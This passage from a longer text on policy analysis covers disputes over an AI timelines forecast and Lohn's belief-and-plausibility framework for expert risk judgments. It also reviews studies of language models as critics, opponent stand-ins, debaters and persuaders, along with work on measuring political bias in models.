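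titotal was right that the research speed part of the model was broken, but the forecast's poor grade on research speed had another cause. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that METR's trial of AI tools had not come out when they wrote the scenario, so they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. An author added, in an exchange on Second Thoughts, that the low score mostly reflects this lower estimate of the starting level, not slow growth. For example, if the scenario had the speed rising from 1.10 to 1.30 in a year, but it actually rose from 1.02 to 1.12, the real rise would be half the predicted one. Measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.10, it would look like a tenth.

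Other forecasters made some of the same errors about 2025. Respondents to a survey that the authors cite predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two. The peculiarities of the scenario's model therefore can't explain all of its errors on benchmarks.

Benchmark scores may also be a weak guide to when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it also notes that Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

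### Acting on a forecast nobody trusts

titotal's deepest objection was to people making life decisions on the basis of such a model. A physicist, titotal wrote, wants strong theory or a good match with existing data first, and this model had neither. People should look for plans that work however AI turns out, and avoid any that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the question. A student deciding whether to go to law school would give up a lot now for benefits over a whole career. If she ignores AGI, she is in effect assuming that it is far away. He agreed about robust plans, but thought that choosing one requires at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

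Readers of the critique were divided. One asked which less shoddy model to use instead. Another answered that they should consult many models, including some in which progress stops, and give this one very little weight. A third said a poor model is not always better than none, citing *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error in it.

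For a policy analyst, titotal's advice works best where a robust option exists. The approval rule in the invented memo applies only to training runs above a stated size, so it costs little if AI progress stalls and no company starts one. But hiring 200 assessors this year makes sense if dangerous systems are two years away and wastes a lot of money if they are 20 years away. The legislature cannot decide how many assessors to hire without some view of when such systems will arrive.

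### Asking for the evidence on each side

Policymakers usually ask experts for a single probability of catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that they also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The person knows of one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides are certainly blank, so a star remains possible on the other 4/6, which he calls plausibility. Asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance, and it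 closes once the person has seen every side.

An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to 1, for the evidence of catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn derives a probability from the first two by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence either way. He applies this to the concerned and sceptical groups of 2023, who started with median probabilities of 25% and 0.1%. They could in principle agree exactly about the case for catastrophe:

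| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

Nobody asked the two groups Lohn's questions, so his numbers only illustrate how much information a single probability can leave out. If the numbers matched the groups' real views, the groups could stop arguing about whether AI is dangerous and turn to the evidence that it is safe. But Lohn infers from the reasons the groups gave that they would also disagree about the evidence for catastrophe.

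The concerned group's row also shows a weakness in the method. Its probability of 25% rests on almost no evidence and depends on leaving the ignorance out of the calculation. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50% from the same three numbers.

Combining several experts' forecasts is harder. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the combined forecast depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which rule the analyst uses to combine them.

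| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so the belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. In the other two rows, the experts partly contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Experts on AI risk have often read the same papers, so Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for them.

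Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give such different answers is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that his measures might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His measures could instead be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. He proposes them mainly to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to improve accuracy.

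His questions should help with that, even for someone who never uses the arithmetic. An adviser who has to describe the evidence against her own conclusion must at least look for some, much as people did when Lord and colleagues told them to consider the opposite. But plausibility is a risky number to give a politician, because it is close to 100% for any disaster nobody has studied, and Lohn expects that "alarmingly large" figures could lead to more aggressive policy.

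The committee could ask both questions about two of the memo's claims. The first is that large training runs sometimes produce unforeseen abilities. The analyst knows of nine that did and 51 that did not, so she has evidence on both sides and her ignorance is small. The second is that an unapproved run will cause a catastrophe in the next ten years. She has almost no evidence for or against this, so her ignorance is nearly total. The members would then have to decide how much delay they are willing to impose on companies like Daniel's because of a risk she can neither show nor rule out.

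## Language models as critics and stand-ins for opponents

An analyst without a rival team, or an opponent willing to answer her questions, can still consult a language model. She can ask it for a steelman, the best case against her memo, which is useful if the argument is sound, no matter who might have made it. She can also ask it to stand in for an opponent, such as the owner of a small AI company, but its answers are useful only if real owners would say much the same.

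A language model can write a critique of a policy or a statement of an opponent's view in a minute. It may well mention a problem that people have complained about online, such as losing a booking for rented computers. If only one person has noticed the problem and has never written about it, the model will come up with it only by luck.

### What one developer counts as fair

According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company's model Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and should be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test by "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support".

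Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as a defence of the Democrats' health policy and a defence of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

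These scores don't measure what the standard describes, because no Democrat or Republican had to recognise their own view in the answer, and a model could do well by writing an equally shallow essay for each party. Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness grades against GPT-5's, and the two models agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two graders can agree and both be wrong, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt had asked.

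In the test's defence, nobody could afford to have partisans read thousands of essays every time a company updates a model. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone who doubts the scores can rerun the test with human judges.

### How to score a model on the Ideological Turing Test

A model could take the test much as a person does. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment in which a questioner talks by text to a person and a model at the same time and tries to tell them apart. In an ideological version, each of 30 company owners who oppose the memo would question a real opponent and a model told to play one, then pick the real one.

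If 30 judges guessed, they would be right 15 times on average, and 20 or more times in about one test in twenty. Twenty correct picks would therefore be good evidence that the model had failed. Fewer than 20 would be only weak evidence that it had passed, because judges who could really pick out the opponent 60% of the time would reach 20 in only 29% of tests. With 300 judges and a threshold of 165 correct picks, the test would detect that ability about 97% of the time.

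The judges might also recognise the model by its speed or perfect spelling rather than its views. It would be safer to collect written answers, edit them into a common style as Brand and colleagues did, and ask owners which came from genuine opponents. Suppose they accept as genuine 70% of the real opponents' answers, 65% of the model's and 40% of those by people who have read only the memo. The model then imitates opponents closely, and the judges have shown that they can reject a poor imitation.

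Passing an Ideological Turing Test would show only that a model can play the role tested. A model that plays small developers well may still play Chinese officials badly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the positions models expressed when told to respond as a voter, a legislator or a justice, and treats those positions as specific to the role rather than as fixed commitments.

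A model can misrepresent the group even if each of its answers passes. It can flatten the group by giving the most common view too often and dropping the rest. Suppose 100 owners each name their main objection to the memo, and the analyst asks a model to answer as an owner 100 times.

| Main objection | Real owners | Simulated owners |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 40 | 85 |
| Cost of compliance | 30 | 15 |
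| Leaks of trade secrets | 20 | 0 |
| Distrust of officials | 10 | 0 |

Owners might accept all 100 simulated answers, because each is something an owner would say, but 45 of them would have to change for the two columns to match. Caricature differs from this flattening because it exaggerates whatever sets the group apart, and only members of the group can be relied on to reject it. Anthropic's even-handedness score would not reveal either fault, since a model can flatten or caricature both sides equally.

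Flattening matters less if the analyst uses the model to prepare for interviews rather than to replace them. A list with two of the four objections is better than a list with one, and she can ask specifically for objections that few owners would raise. She can't use the model to find out how many owners hold each view.

### A model as devil's advocate in a group

A model can also join a meeting and argue against the group. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 in 138 groups of three. Each group did a hidden-profile task like the earlier one about choosing a pilot, but with three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, every member knew four facts that the whole group shared and two that nobody else knew.

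After each new message, GPT-5 rated how much the group would benefit from a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an objection from a devil's advocate. If the highest rating was above 70 out of 100, it wrote the one it had rated highest. It did not have the facts about the candidates. In some groups it wrote privately to each member, and in others it wrote to the whole group at once. The control groups had no facilitator.

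| | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | Private facts mentioned about that candidate, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 writing to each member privately | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 writing to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

This is a large gain, and the task had a right answer. But the groups received all three kinds of help, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from opposition. Sharing more information explains at most part of it. When GPT-5 wrote privately, the groups mentioned only slightly more private facts than the control groups, a difference that could be due to chance, yet they did as well as the groups that shared the most.

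How Córdova and colleagues scored the groups suggests another explanation. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 had more than four times the odds of a unanimous vote. Suppose that in 100 groups without help, 33 agree on the best candidate and another 24 have two members in favour and one holdout. A facilitator that only persuaded the holdouts would raise the score to 57% without changing the majority's choice in any group. To separate these explanations, researchers could give some groups only summaries and others only objections, and report how many individuals chose correctly.

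Other experiments have measured how people feel about the model more than what they decide. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three seniors and one junior. When a model posted counterarguments of its own, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also send a private objection to the model, which the model reworded and posted as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. This arrangement also removes one advantage of authentic dissent, because the seniors never learn that a colleague believes the objection.

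In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said that a model playing devil's advocate made them feel less alone. Another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles researchers give language models, cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a model that challenged the majority's opinion had little effect on whether groups used advice from an AI appropriately.

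### Forecasting, debate and checking for errors

Models can help forecasters without opposing them. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people one of two assistants while they answered forecasting questions. The researchers designed one to give advice in the style of a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. They report that language-model assistants improve human forecasting accuracy. This is evidence for consulting a model but not for asking it to disagree, because neither assistant was designed to challenge the forecaster's view. A third assistant that argued only against each person's first forecast would test whether opposition improves accuracy further.

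*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) comes closer to testing opposition. People judged disputed factual claims after hearing either two AI advisers argue opposite sides or a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Debate helped, but the single adviser is a weak comparison because anyone who always believed it would be right only half the time. The debaters also supplied evidence on both sides, so their advantage could come from the extra information. A neutral adviser that listed the same evidence without arguing would be a better comparison.

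A debate also helps only if the judge can follow it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used models as judges on questions of code and logic. Debate improved on the alternatives only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, as when Gemini 3 Flash judged debates between copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The analyst may know enough to judge a debate about how legislatures work but not one about how companies divide up a training run.

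The closest test of a model as a red team is a study in which teams checked published research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce social science findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it. The AI-assisted teams did better than the teams that ChatGPT led, but no better than the teams without AI. Models improve quickly, so this result may not hold for newer ones. But researchers who want to claim that a model makes a good critic should still compare it with people who get the same time and no model.

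### Helping scientists agree on a test

The scientists in the adversarial collaboration by Mellers and colleagues already agreed that people overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a picture, but disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when those faces also belong to a minority in their own community. The models did not argue for either side.

The models extracted each side's claims, organised them and drafted experiments to test the central disagreements. The scientists improved the drafts and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the faces and the community the participants came from. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when that group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

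The new data are the most likely reason for that convergence, and Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one that used no AI. They suggest that the models made it easier to work together and made the process seem fairer, which is plausible, since neither side had to accept a summary written by its opponents. A model could also draft tests for the concerned and sceptical groups, but the result they most want would not be available until 2100.

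### Sorting the arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* used language models to map a dispute without asking the people in it. A September 2026 revision covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. The first version had definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The revision adds forecasts and calls moral premises "evaluative".

DeepSeek and Claude each summarised what a guest had said about AI and extracted the reasoning. GPT-4.1 compared their outputs and made the final decision. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that couldn't both be true. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

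| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Employment: share of premises | Employment: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The speakers often discussed present facts but seldom disagreed about them. Values account for about one in nine root disagreements on existential risk. They matter less than causes and forecasts, though the first version's summary might wrongly suggest that they play no part. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in a third debate, about AI companions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

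Two doctoral students checked part of the output. They extracted the reasoning from 30 summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the researchers improved the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

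The students worked from summaries written by the models, so they could not have noticed points the summaries left out. They checked the chains of reasoning, but not the later step in which the models decided where two speakers disagreed and about what. For that step, the paper reports how often the models agreed with each other, which would not reveal a mistake they all made.

About three-quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the speaker had never stated, which the models supplied by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. This interpretive charity carries the same risk that spoiled the steelman of Daniel's argument. *Why They Disagree* notes in its defence that the 2023 project on AI risk, whose participants could speak for themselves, also traced the dispute to causes and forecasts. A direct check would be to send Yann LeCun and a few other guests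 their own chains and ask them to identify any errors.

### When a persuasive case is not a sound one

People who ask a model for the best case against their view may get one more persuasive than its merits justify. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

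The models' human rivals included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether listeners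 felt that the persuader had made things up.

An analyst learns little about her memo from finding a model's steelman convincing. Suppose the steelman contains 37 claims, four of them false. If she checks five at random, she will miss all four false claims more than half the time. She would do better to ask the model which three claims would most damage her conclusion if true, and check those.

The best reply to this worry comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who suggest that people may end up better informed. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. The models' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is too late to help an analyst who has to finish a memo within days. She is better protected by being able to ask the same model to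 attack the steelman it has just written, which the people in the experiment had no chance to do.

### The developer's own interest

The memo's approval rule would regulate the companies that make the best models, so an analyst who asks one of those models to criticise the memo is consulting a product of an interested party. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt public disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer might oppose the rule as a burden or welcome it as an obstacle to smaller rivals, so its model could be slanted either way. The slant could also be unintended. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, distinguish bias that a prompt introduces from bias already latent in the model.

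Developers' own measurements can't rule out bias in responses about AI regulation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But if less than 0.01% of responses concern AI regulation, all of those could be biased and the estimate could still be correct.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical method that looks for shifts in a model's answers to many prompts on related topics. The method doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, so outsiders can use it to check proprietary models for a slant. It can show that somebody may have steered a model, but not which side of an analyst's argument is right.

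A developer's interest in a question doesn't make its model's arguments about it wrong. Daniel has an interest too, and he was right about the rented computers. The analyst can also ask models from companies that disagree about regulation, and give particular weight to a checked argument that goes against the interest of the model's developer. If the models all overlook the same objection, she will need someone like Daniel to point it out.
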